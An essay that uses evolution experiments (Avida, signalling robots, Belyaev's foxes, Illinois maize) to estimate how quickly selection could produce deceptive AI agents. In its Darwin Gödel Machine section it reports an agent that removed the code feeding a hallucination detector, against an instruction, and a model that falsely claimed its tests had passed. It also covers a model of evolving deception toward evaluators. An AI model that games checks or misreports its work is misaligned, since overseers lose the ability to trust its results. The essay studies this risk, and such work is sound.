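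These mutations could not have been recognised by their immediate effects. The largest one in each lineage was neutral for fitness in two cases, harmful in one and beneficial in one. The harmful one raised the share of successful restarts by 64 percentage points. Potentiation could also fall. In the lineage just described, it passed 50% at step 432 but fell back to 20% by step 480, because mutations had dismantled some useful instructions that the organism wasn't using yet. Ferguson and Ofria chose short lineages to save computing time, so such large jumps may be less typical than these four cases suggest.

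### Robots that conceal food

Robots with small neural networks have evolved useful behaviour much faster. Floreano and Keller's 2010 review, *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, reports that a few hundred generations are enough for robots to evolve homing, strategies for chasing and escaping, and altruism.

In the experiments closest to deception, groups of ten simulated robots foraged in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each moment spent at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. Robots could also emit blue light, which the others could see. Emitting it carried no penalty, but attracting other robots to the food put a robot's own place there at risk, because only eight of the ten could feed at once.

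Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved 100 groups of robots for 500 generations and repeated this 20 times under each of four conditions. The conditions differed in whether the robots in a group were identical or unrelated, and in whether the researchers bred from the best individuals or the best groups.

Honest signals evolved when the best groups of identical robots were selected to breed. Robots signalled mainly near the food in 12 of the 20 runs and near the poison in the other eight. Signalling near the food worked better, but no run switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have miscommunicated with the others, so a fitness valley separated the two systems.

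Getting signalling started poses a similar problem. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* points out that a signal and the response to it may each be useless or harmful without the other. But robots that had found the food stayed there, so even random flashes of blue light made the area around it brighter. Moving towards blue light was therefore useful before any signal had evolved.

When the researchers put unrelated robots in groups and bred from the best individuals, the robots evolved misleading signals, emitting light away from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, other robots were still attracted to the light. These groups did worse than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled. When the researchers kept the robots unrelated but bred from the best groups instead, the ability to signal improved performance.

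Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed the competitive case in more detail, with 1,000 robots per generation and 20 independent lines. To measure how much the light revealed, they divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by brightness. If the food lay in the quarter of rank q for a share p of the time, the information was

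I = 1 − H / log 4, where H = −Σ p log p

This is 0 if brightness is unrelated to the food's direction, and 1 if the direction can always be inferred from brightness. The average peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. It would be 0.12 if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time and in each of the other three about 16% of the time.

By then, robots that flashed at the food were attracting competitors, so robots that stayed dark there scored higher. Information fell steeply between generations 16 and 46. After generation 52, robots were consistently less likely to emit light near the food than near the poison.

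The robots never evolved to conceal the food completely. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by emitting light near the food. Selection against emitting light there weakened until mutation balanced it. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near the food, but 11.2% emitted it there more than half the time.

### Whether the robots had a strategy

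The robots emitted less light at the food than elsewhere, so they did not simply dim their lights everywhere. But this may need only a simple rule. Each robot in the 2009 experiment had 11 inputs, and its 33 genes set the strengths of the connections from these inputs to two motors and the light. A strong negative connection from the food sensor to the light would keep the light off at the food. The strengths were random in the first generation, so about half of the robots should already have had a negative connection there, and selection mainly had to spread and strengthen it.

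The robots also had almost no memory. In the 2007 version, the signal from touching food faded by half in about 0.7 seconds. The network could react to light from other robots, so in principle a robot could have behaved differently when competitors were near. But Mitri and colleagues measured light by location, and their results don't show that robots checked whether competitors were near. Concealment worked because of how other robots responded, but it falls short of a strategic trait because there is no evidence that a robot changed its approach when those responses changed.

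*After 150 years of watching*, an article on animal behaviour, notes that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge at low levels of complexity. It suggests comparing cases by how complex the deception is or by the range of contexts in which it works. By that standard, the robots' concealment ranks low.

The misleading lights seem to meet Boudry's narrow definition of deception, since they benefited the sender and affected how many copies it left. They evolved within 500 generations. Boudry's figure of thousands was for a desire for self-preservation or dominance, so this result doesn't refute it, but the simplest deception clearly needs far fewer. The experiments also complicate the domestication argument. The researchers chose a harmless goal, time spent at food, and deception evolved because it helped individuals reach that goal. However, the researchers weren't trying to prevent deception,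 whereas an AI company presumably would be.

### Strategies for a repeated game

A more flexible kind of exploitation evolved in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, had won two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

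Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, then tried to evolve strategies. Each strategy had 70 genes, which allowed about 10²¹ possible strategies. Sixty-four of the genes each gave the move for one possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six supplied an imaginary history for the start of the game. Axelrod began with 20 random strategies, scored them against eight fixed opponents from the second tournament, and bred from the more successful ones for 50 generations.

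Each run tried only about 1,000 strategies, but the typical result did about as well as Tit for Tat and usually resembled it. In 11 of 40 runs, the median strategy did substantially better. These strategies defected on the first move and used the other player's reaction to decide what to do next. They exploited one opponent that allowed it and settled into mutual cooperation with most of the others. No strategy submitted to the tournament had managed this.

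This fits the definition of a strategic trait better than the robots' concealment does, because the same strategy takes different routes to a high score depending on how its opponent reacts. But it is still a list of 70 fixed choices, many of which can improve the score even when some of the others are wrong, and this helps explain why it evolved so quickly. The opponents also never changed. Axelrod notes that if they had been subject to selection too, the exploited one would have become rarer, and the exploiters would have destroyed the basis of their own success.

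When Axelrod had the evolving strategies play each other instead, cooperation fell at first because few players reciprocated. After 10 or 20 generations, strategies that did began to spread, and average scores rose. Competition therefore doesn't always favour the most exploitative agents.

Axelrod's strategies could never remember more than three rounds, however long they evolved. In a 1991 model where strategies occasionally made mistakes, Kristian Lindgren allowed mutations that lengthened their memory of both players' past moves. Strategies could then become more complex than the ones the model started with, although Lindgren still supplied the kind of mutation that made this possible.

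### Comparing the counts

| Experiment | Population | Generations run | Starting controller | What earned a reward | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabowski and colleagues | Up to 3,600 | About 11,200 | Program that could only copy itself | New path cells, minus steps off the path | Step-counting in 1 of 50 populations, working on both kinds of path by generation 9,625 |
| Ferguson and Ofria | Up to 3,600 | About 3,600 | Program that could only copy itself | Correct moves, minus wrong ones | Learning in 16 of 200 populations |
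| Floreano and colleagues | 1,000 | 500 | Random network with 30 connections | Time at food, minus time at poison | Honest or misleading signals, depending on the condition |
| Mitri and colleagues | 1,000 | 500 | Random network with 33 connections | Time at food, minus time at poison | Less light at food by about generation 52 |
| Axelrod, fixed opponents | 20 | 50 | Random list of 70 choices | Average score in the game | Strategies about as good as Tit for Tat, and better in 11 of 40 runs |

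None of these runs came near a million generations. The robots and game strategies needed far fewer than a thousand, but their designers had already built most of what the behaviour required. A robot's sensors, motors and light were connected from the start, so evolution only had to adjust the strengths of the connections. In Avida, evolution had to assemble a working program, which took much longer. Pontes and colleagues make a similar point about earlier studies of learning, in which evolution adjusted connections in neural networks that were already suited to forming associations.

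Generation counts also don't show how many variants were tried, and that number differs widely between studies. Axelrod's runs involved about 1,000 variants, while Mitri and colleagues' lines had gone through about 52,000 by generation 52. If each of Ferguson and Ofria's generations contained 3,600 new organisms, a run involved about 13 million births, which comes to roughly 160 million for each population that ended up learning, counting unsuccessful runs.

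Boudry's lower figure of thousands of generations is therefore reasonable for assembling a modest new behaviour from simple instructions, though many populations would still fail to evolve it. Adjusting a controller that can already produce the behaviour takes fewer generations. The experiments don't test his higher figure, because none was designed to evolve a drive for survival or power.

### From one behaviour to a general drive

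Such a drive would have to guide behaviour in many different situations. An agent with a drive for survival might copy itself when it expects a shutdown, look for money when it can't pay for a server, and make itself useful when its owner is thinking of replacing it. A robot that turns off its light at the food has only one response to one situation, with no tendency to conceal anything else.

If evolution had to build a general drive out of separate responses like this, each setting might need its own period of selection. Knowing that one response took fifty generations would then be little help in estimating the total. Learning can reduce the number of generations needed, because organisms that could relearn signs coped with changes that none of their ancestors had met. But very few populations evolved this ability, and it lasted only where signs changed during an organism's life. General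 dispositions would probably have more of an advantage under selection across many different jobs than under selection in a single, predictable job, which would favour narrow tricks.

Even the relearning organisms were flexible only about how to follow a path, and they could not apply what they learned to another goal. By contrast, if an agent can already plan in many settings, a change in what it plans for could affect its behaviour in all of them at once. How many generations that change would take depends on how the agent represents its goals, which cannot be inferred from these small controllers.

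## How fast selection spreads and extends what is already there

If a few agents in a population already plan for something new, selection only has to spread that change, and we can calculate how long this takes. Suppose a share p of the population has a trait, and each carrier leaves w copies for every copy that a non-carrier leaves. The odds of the trait, p/(1 − p), then multiply by w in every generation:

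odds after n generations = starting odds × wⁿ

Going from 1% to 99% raises the odds from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The number of generations this takes is the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of w.

| Advantage of carriers | From 1% to 99% | From one in a million to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (w = 2) | 13 generations | 27 generations |
| 10% (w = 1.1) | 96 generations | 193 generations |
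| 1% (w = 1.01) | 924 generations | 1,850 generations |

As in Lo and Zhao's model, the trait's initial rarity matters fairly little. The size of its advantage matters much more, but if somebody already has the trait, even a 1% advantage can let it take over in fewer than the thousands of generations Boudry mentions.

The formula assumes that the advantage stays the same as the trait becomes common, which it didn't for the robots that hid food. It also assumes that every copy keeps the trait. While a trait is rare, losing it in a fraction m of copies reduces the multiplier from w to w(1 − m). A habit with a 10% advantage therefore can't spread if retraining removes it from more than about 9% of the copies.

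### The breeder's equation

Many traits vary by degree, so there are no clear carriers to count. Breeders instead predict the change in the average:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that the offspring inherit. The response, R, is the resulting change in the population's average.

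Suppose a breeder's rabbits weigh 2 kg on average, and the breeder mates a group averaging 2.6 kg, so the selection differential S is 0.6 kg. If the heritability is 0.35, the next generation should gain 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 kg and average 2.21 kg. The rest of the parents' extra weight came from things like better food, which they don't pass on. In terms of the Price equation, selection adds 0.6 kg and transmission subtracts 0.39 kg.

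With a heritability of 0.08, the gain would be only about 0.05 kg, and with a heritability of zero there would be no gain, however strictly the breeder selected. A company that copies last month's top sales agents could also gain nothing. If those agents sold the most only because they happened to get the keenest customers, their copies will sell no more than the average agent did.

If the breeder selects for heavier rabbits one year and equally strongly for lighter ones the next, the two responses roughly cancel. The equation is most reliable over a few generations, because selection and changes in the environment can alter heritability.

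### The Siberian foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a colour variant of the red fox, for tameness alone. He started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia (Trut 1999, *Early Canid Domestication*). Lyudmila Trut joined the experiment early and later led it. Her team found that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively the foxes reacted to people.

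The researchers offered each fox pup food by hand and tried to stroke it, repeating the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. In later years, they typically bred from only 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes, because they wanted any change to come from breeding.

In *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, a 2017 article with Lee Dugatkin, Trut writes that most of the early foxes were aggressive or cowered at the back of their cages. The foxes bred once a year. In the fourth and fifth generations, some pups wagged their tails when she approached. In the sixth, about 2% of the foxes eagerly sought human contact, whining and licking people as dogs do. The share of these "elite" foxes, as the researchers called them, rose to 18% by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70–80% after 30 to 35 generations.

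The odds of being elite grew by about 80% per generation between the sixth and tenth generations, but by only about 9% per generation over the next ten. By 2017, after 58 generations, the elite share was still about 70%.

The breeder's equation helps explain how behaviour that looked new could appear so soon. The team bred from the tamest 10% of foxes in each generation (Dugatkin 2018, *The silver fox domestication experiment*). If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 10% average about 1.75 standard deviations above the population mean. With a heritability of 0.35, tameness would rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. If the variation stayed the same, the average fox after five generations would be tamer than all but about one in 900 of the original population.

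The team also bred a strain for aggression, then moved embryos between aggressive and tame mothers. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers, even when an aggressive foster mother growled at them for approaching people.

### Whether the founders were already tame

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) disputes the popular story that Belyaev turned wild foxes into dog-like animals in ten generations. The first fox farm on Prince Edward Island in Canada opened in 1887, and in 1928 a fur-trade promoter supplied 65 pairs of foxes to start fur farming in Russia. Researchers tested 24 of the experimental foxes, and mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit from their mothers, linked all of them to Canada. At one generation a year, farmers could have bred the foxes' ancestors for about 70 generations before Belyaev started.

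Lord and colleagues found no record that farmers deliberately bred foxes for friendliness. But most wild foxes would not breed in captivity, and experts at the time thought docile foxes bred better, so farming may have selected for tameness anyway. Photographs from 1922 show island foxes that seem comfortable with people. Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev selected among genetic differences that already existed. They point out that dogs bred from nervous founders changed within three generations, but few of the wild otters Belyaev tried to breed reproduced, and he abandoned that experiment.

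Belyaev's colleague Trut acknowledged in 1999 that the founding foxes were already tamer than wild foxes and that farm life had changed them genetically. But Dugatkin later described them as "what amounted to a population of wild foxes", a view that Lord and colleagues dispute.

The geneticist Anna Kukekova, who studies the Russian foxes, replied in The New York Times' *Why Are These Foxes Tame?* (2019) that Belyaev had bred foxes that behaved totally differently from the farmed foxes he began with. She said old photographs were not scientific evidence, and that nothing showed the Canadian foxes seeking human company, as Belyaev's did. The biologist Adam Wilkins called the paper "deeply flawed", mainly because he thinks tameness brings a set of physical changes with it, such as floppy ears and white patches.

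Much of the dispute concerns this supposed domestication syndrome. Lord and colleagues say that white patches and floppy ears already occurred on the Canadian farms. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, a small preliminary study, supports their view. It found that the skulls of farmed foxes differed more from those of wild foxes than from those of foxes bred for tameness. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues accept some of the points about the foxes' history but consider the criteria for the syndrome too strict. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that domesticated animals are all tamer by definition, and that the evidence for other shared traits is weak.

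The two sides disagree less about the speed of selection. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the Russian foxes, also infers from the rapid response that the founders already had the relevant genetic differences. Kukekova could still be right that the behaviour was new, since many founders might each have had a few of the genes for friendliness while none had enough to seek people out. Six generations is therefore how long it took to make farmed foxes tamer, and we can infer little from it about how long domesticating a wild population would take.

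### A century of maize

If a trait can be measured exactly, it is easier to check whether selection has taken it beyond what any founder had. In 1896, C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein content of its kernels. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) describes how Hopkins started with one variety, Burr's White, and created four strains by selecting for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. For most of the experiment, the breeders kept about one ear in five to plant the next year.

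*Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations:

| | Starting population | Selected for more | Selected for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |

When Dudley and a colleague grew different generations side by side, the latest high-protein plants averaged about 27% protein and the latest high-oil plants about 22% oil. The strains had moved far beyond the starting range. After 61 generations, the average plant in each selected strain was already outside the range of all unselected maize.

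Oil content in the high-oil strain rose by about 0.22 percentage points per generation over the first nine generations, and was still rising by 0.16 points per generation in generations 59 to 100. Meanwhile, the realized heritability, which is the response divided by the selection differential, fell from 0.50 to 0.08. The selection differential must therefore have grown from about 0.4 points to about 2. This is plausible because the ears came to differ more in oil content, so the best ears were further above the average.

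After 48 generations, the researchers started selecting some plants from each strain in the opposite direction. All four reversed strains eventually responded, so the original strains still contained useful variation. But the two low strains made no further progress after generation 76. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes this to the difficulty of measuring very small amounts of oil and to the plant's need for some protein.

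The number of generations also depended on the breeding programme. A Chinese programme raised the oil content of a different maize population from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 cycles of selection, according to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*. The Illinois strain had reached about 16.6% by generation 70. (A cycle can include more than one generation of crossing, so the two counts aren't exactly comparable.)

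### How a population can pass its best founder

*Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the high-oil and low-oil strains, and that none accounted for more than 2% of it. Dudley estimates that only 20 to 25% of the relevant gene copies in Burr's White were the high-oil versions.

Selection can make an extremely rare combination of genes common without adding any new ones. Suppose that 50 genes affect oil content, each plant has two copies of each gene, and a quarter of all copies are high-oil versions. If plants inherit the genes independently, the chance that all 100 of a plant's copies are high-oil is 0.25¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰, so no field would ever contain such a plant. But if selection raises the share of high-oil versions to 99%, the chance becomes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

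This depended on sexual reproduction, which let the breeders combine high-oil gene versions from different plants. If they had only copied the plant with the most oil, they would have ended up with a field of that plant and no further increase in oil. Similarly, a company that copies its best agent unchanged can't improve on that agent, but it might do so by combining features from several agents or by training the best one further.

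Some of the maize's progress may have come from new mutations. Dudley mentions one geneticist who considers them necessary to explain the results, and *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* says new mutations best explain why flour beetles kept enough variation to respond to 130 generations of selection. Dudley thinks the long response in maize could be due to many genes whose high-oil versions were rare at first, and suspects that some gene versions began to matter only after selection had changed the genes around them. The environment also affected progress. After farmers added nitrogen fertilizer in generation 53, the high-protein strain gained 0.26 percentage points per generation, up from 0.14.

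### Between creating and favouring

Every founder of the maize population could already make oil, but none had 20% oil. Selection produced this new degree of an existing trait by bringing together gene versions that had been scattered across the population, so the maize doesn't fit neatly into either category, creating a trait or only favouring it. The result is consistent with Neander's argument, since plants with 20% oil would practically never have arisen if selection had not first made the high-oil gene versions common.

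Selection seems to have done something similar to the foxes' behaviour. Ordinary fox pups begin to show fear at about six weeks, while the tame pups begin at nine weeks or later, which gives the tame pups longer to get used to people. Some of the tame adults' dog-like calls also seem to be puppy calls that they never lost. Much of the new friendliness may therefore have come from extending or redirecting behaviour that foxes already had.

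If AI agents already differ in how readily they mislead people, and new agents inherit these differences and can combine them, selection could produce agents more deceptive than any in the original population, perhaps within tens of generations. Selection for one trait could also cause unwanted changes in others, as in the maize, where starch fell as oil and protein rose.

The maize and fox experiments give no such reason to expect quick results when a trait needs parts that no individual in the population has. Fur farmers tried for decades to breed foxes that would reproduce more than once a year, and Trut reports that all their attempts failed. She attributes this to little or no genetic variation in the timing of reproduction. In the breeder's equation, that means a heritability close to zero, so even very strict selection would produce almost no change. In Belyaev's tame strain, a few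 females mated twice in a year, but in 40 years no pup from an out-of-season mating survived to adulthood.

We also can't use the equation to predict when a missing part will appear. An observer could use early gains in oil to estimate the oil content of the next few generations of maize, but not to predict when maize would acquire a new organ. Likewise, if agents become slightly more evasive each round, we can't use that trend to predict when they will first coordinate a secret plan, because they might need an ability that none of them has.

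## How many rounds of selection AI systems undergo and where their variation comes from

Generations of AI systems are harder to count than those of farmed foxes, which breed once a year. AI systems produce descendants in several ways at once, and the number of rounds of selection differs enormously from one way to another.

| Level | What descendants inherit | Who or what selects | Rounds in succession | Variants |
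|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public releases | Mostly methods, data and code | Companies, customers and regulators | Tens | Tens at a time |
| Fine-tuned open models | Weights | Developers who adapt them | Usually one to three, rarely close to 40 | About two million |
| Weight updates in training | Weights, slightly changed | A measure of error or reward | Perhaps a million per run | One |
| Agents that rewrite their own code | Code and prompts | Tests that people chose | At most about 40 in one well-documented run | 80 in that run |

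The figures for releases and weight updates are rough estimates. A company that releases three models a year goes through 30 rounds of selection in a decade and would need more than 300 years to reach 1,000. Companies also borrow from one another, so it is often unclear which earlier model counts as the parent.

### Family trees of open models

Ancestry is clearer when developers download an open-weight model, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) and publish the result. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced such links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, but only 40,922 chains that reached a grandchild and 10,965 that reached a great-grandchild. Because each fine-tuned model in these trees has one parent,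 these counts imply that about 79% were a single step from a model with no recorded parent. A few lineages reached nearly 40 generations.

Users also mostly download models near the top of these trees. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of downloads went to models derived two or more times.

A small advantage has little effect over three generations. If models with some trait have twice as many fine-tuned children as other models, the trait's share rises from 1% to about 7%. But popularity can differ far more than twofold. If each model with the trait has 500 children and every other model has one, the share rises from 1% to 83% in a single generation. A habit in one very popular base model could therefore become common without any cumulative selection.

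Laufer and colleagues also found that fine-tuned siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation should make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each of two children changes ten at random. Each child then differs from the parent in ten traits, but the children differ from each other in nearly 20. If developers instead make the same ten changes to both, the children are identical. The data suggest something closer to the second case, with developers changing different copies in similar ways.

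The individual traits show the same tendency. Parent and child models had different licences in 15% of cases, a very high mutation rate by biological standards, and 84% of those changes went in the same direction along a single ordering of the licences. However, the study compared descriptions of models, not their behaviour, so its data can't show whether developers are spreading a strategic trait. Some of the resemblance between siblings may also come from software that fills in descriptions automatically.

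### Why a gradient step is not simply a generation

Training involves many more rounds than a lineage of fine-tuned models does. If a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and updates the weights after every 10 million, it makes a million updates. If each update counted as a generation, a single training run would come close to Boudry's higher figure of millions of rounds.

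An ordinary training update changes a single model rather than selecting among competing variants. The training program calculates how the loss, a measure of the model's error, would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, a procedure called gradient descent. Patterns inside the model can gain or lose influence, as Mallen and Shlegeris describe, but the update doesn't copy some models more than others.

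Selection among random mutants can nevertheless follow the same path. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a simple procedure:

1. Add a small random number to every weight of a neural network.
2. If the loss falls or stays the same, keep the mutant.
3. If the loss rises by ΔU, keep the mutant with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise return to the parent.
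4. Repeat.

Here β sets how strict the selection is. When the mutations are very small, the weights x, averaged over many independent runs, follow

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U

where U is the loss, ∇U is its gradient (the direction in which it rises fastest) and σ is the typical size of the change to each weight. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Any single run follows the same course with random noise added. If selection is so strict that no harmful mutant survives, the average direction is the same, but the speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

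The procedure doesn't need a population, because each mutant is compared only with its parent. Whitelam and colleagues tested it in simulations, including one in which a network with 7,489 weights and biases learned a sine curve. The average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. The match fails when mutations are large, and it doesn't extend to more complicated methods, such as those that change the network's structure.

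We can use their result to estimate how many rounds of mutation equal one gradient step. Under strict selection, a round moves the weights by an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, in the most useful direction. In a network with N weights, a typical mutation has a total length of about σ√N, but most of that movement is in other directions. A gradient step of the same length moves entirely in the useful direction, so it is equivalent to about √(2πN) rounds. That is about 217 rounds for the network in the simulation, and 2.5 million for a network with a trillion weights.

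This estimate is crude because it assumes that the slope stays the same throughout the step. But it suggests that counting each update as one generation would greatly understate how much blind selection a training run can replace. On these assumptions, a million updates to a trillion-weight model would correspond to 2.5 trillion rounds of random mutation.

Gradient descent shares a weakness with selection by small mutations. If a trait reduces the loss only when all its parts are present, no gradient leads towards it, just as Avida's populations had no intermediate rewards to guide them when only EQU earned a reward. A million updates could greatly strengthen a slightly useful habit without ever assembling such a trait.

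### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A language model can propose a larger change because it can partly predict what is likely to work. The best-documented case is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It began with one agent, made up of a language model and the code that controls how it works. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The language model's weights never changed, so only the code around it evolved.

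Each cycle has four stages:

1. **Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few working children.
2. **Rewriting it.** A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement. The parent then makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
3. **Testing the child.** The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get further tests.
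4. **Archiving it.** A child that still works joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be chosen.

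After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, up from 20% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included replacing specific text instead of overwriting a whole file, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best one. These changes also helped a newer language model, which solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

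Each cycle produced one new agent, so the 80 cycles were 80 births, not 80 generations. About 51% of the new agents on SWE-bench still worked, and since only working agents could become parents, no lineage could be much more than 40 steps long. The Avida populations that evolved EQU had about 57 million births per run. The tasks are too different to compare their difficulty directly, and the agents began with a language model that could already program. But random changes to an agent's code would have been very unlikely to produce a better editing tool in 80 attempts.

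The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. At that rate, a thousand cycles would take about half a year and cost $275,000, while a million would take about 480 years. Cheaper models and more parallel runs would reduce these figures, but for now such systems are too slow and expensive to go through as many failures as evolution usually does.

Keeping weaker agents seems to have helped. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored worse than their parents, much as some of Avida's lineages passed through harmful mutations. The final score was only 39.7% when Zhang and colleagues always bred from the highest scorer, and 23% when they kept only the latest working agent. They report repeated runs only for Polyglot, so chance may explain part of the difference on SWE-bench.

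The agents also became better at producing descendants. When the original agent made all the changes, the final score was 39%, and only about a third of the new agents still worked. Selection had improved the source of variation, which gave the later rounds an advantage that random mutation doesn't normally provide.

### An agent that gamed its score

In the main runs, Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour or of agents memorising test answers. They did find an agent gaming its score in a separate run of 150 cycles, which selected agents for not making up tool results. Given a very long input, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a set of tests and all had passed, when it had run none.

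To detect made-up tool results, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever it actually used a tool. Markers in text the model had written itself showed that it was imitating a tool's output. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector could no longer catch made-up results. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating.

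The new code replaced the markers with a tidier record of each tool call, so the language model may not have been trying to defeat the detector. Selection for a high score would favour the change either way. Two modifications is very few, but the agent only had to lose something the detector relied on. The snowflake yeast similarly formed clusters quickly because a mutation had disabled a gene. An agent that had to build a convincing false record might need many more modifications.

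Zhang and colleagues kept the agents from seeing the code that checked for markers, and they report that gaming was more common when the agents could see it. A language model that can read the test can aim its changes at the test's weaknesses, whereas a random mutation would exploit them only by chance.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Language models also propose the changes in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, but its population consists of solutions to a problem rather than agents. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how, in each generation, a language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, and fixed code runs and scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people supply the instructions, the first program and the scoring code, and the system keeps only correct programs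 with high scores. It also preserves variety through methods such as dividing the population into separate "islands".

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the language model's weights stay the same throughout the search. The programs can therefore keep improving without giving the model any new disposition. A program that multiplies matrices has no user to mislead, although a flawed scoring rule could reward one that gives wrong answers.

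AlphaEvolve can change whole codebases, whereas earlier systems of this kind evolved single short functions (*Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms*, 2026). One proposal can therefore contain several changes that are useful only together. Suppose a trait needs two changes, each of which arises at random in one copy in 10,000. If neither helps alone and both must arise at once, it takes about 100 million copies to get them. If a language model identifies the two as useful together and includes both in one proposal out of 100, it takes about 100 proposals. No intermediate form has to survive, so a fitness valley between the old design and the new one doesn't block the change.

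Directed variation still depends on the model to come up with the change. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a shortage of good ideas can hold back the search, so its system, DeepEvolve, adds outside research to the process. Directed variation may save few failed attempts, or none, when the model can't predict roughly what would work.

Some newer systems also change how the search works. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides evolution by how productive an agent's whole branch of descendants is. This resembles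 the experiment in which Barnett and colleagues selected bacterial lineages for how readily they produced the next useful mutant.

### Harris's tree of designs

Harris's mathematical model of self-designing AI also centers on the success of a whole branch. Harris replaces random mutation with an infinite tree in which each program branches to the programs it might design next, each with a fixed probability. People set a program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants get. No line of descent returns to an earlier program, whereas later mutations in DNA can reverse earlier ones.

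Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. In the simplest counterexample, every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last. Selection has no effect because all programs leave the same number of successors, so average fitness can fall to zero. In the Price equation, all of that decline would appear in the transmission term.

Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that reachable programs attain or approach. The locked copies prevent the population from losing a good design, and the fittest of them eventually outgrow everything else. For example, suppose a locked line with a fitness of 2 starts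 at one millionth the size of a population whose average fitness stays at 1.5. The line catches up after about 48 generations.

A developer could approximate the locking condition by saving every successful model and continuing to run copies of it. Without this condition, a population could keep replacing good designs with worse ones.

Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from an AI system's real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values. Both can do so together because the model assumes that a program's descendants inherit capability and deceptiveness independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. This result would no longer follow if deceptive agents wrote unreliable code, or if testers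 caught them and cut their resources.

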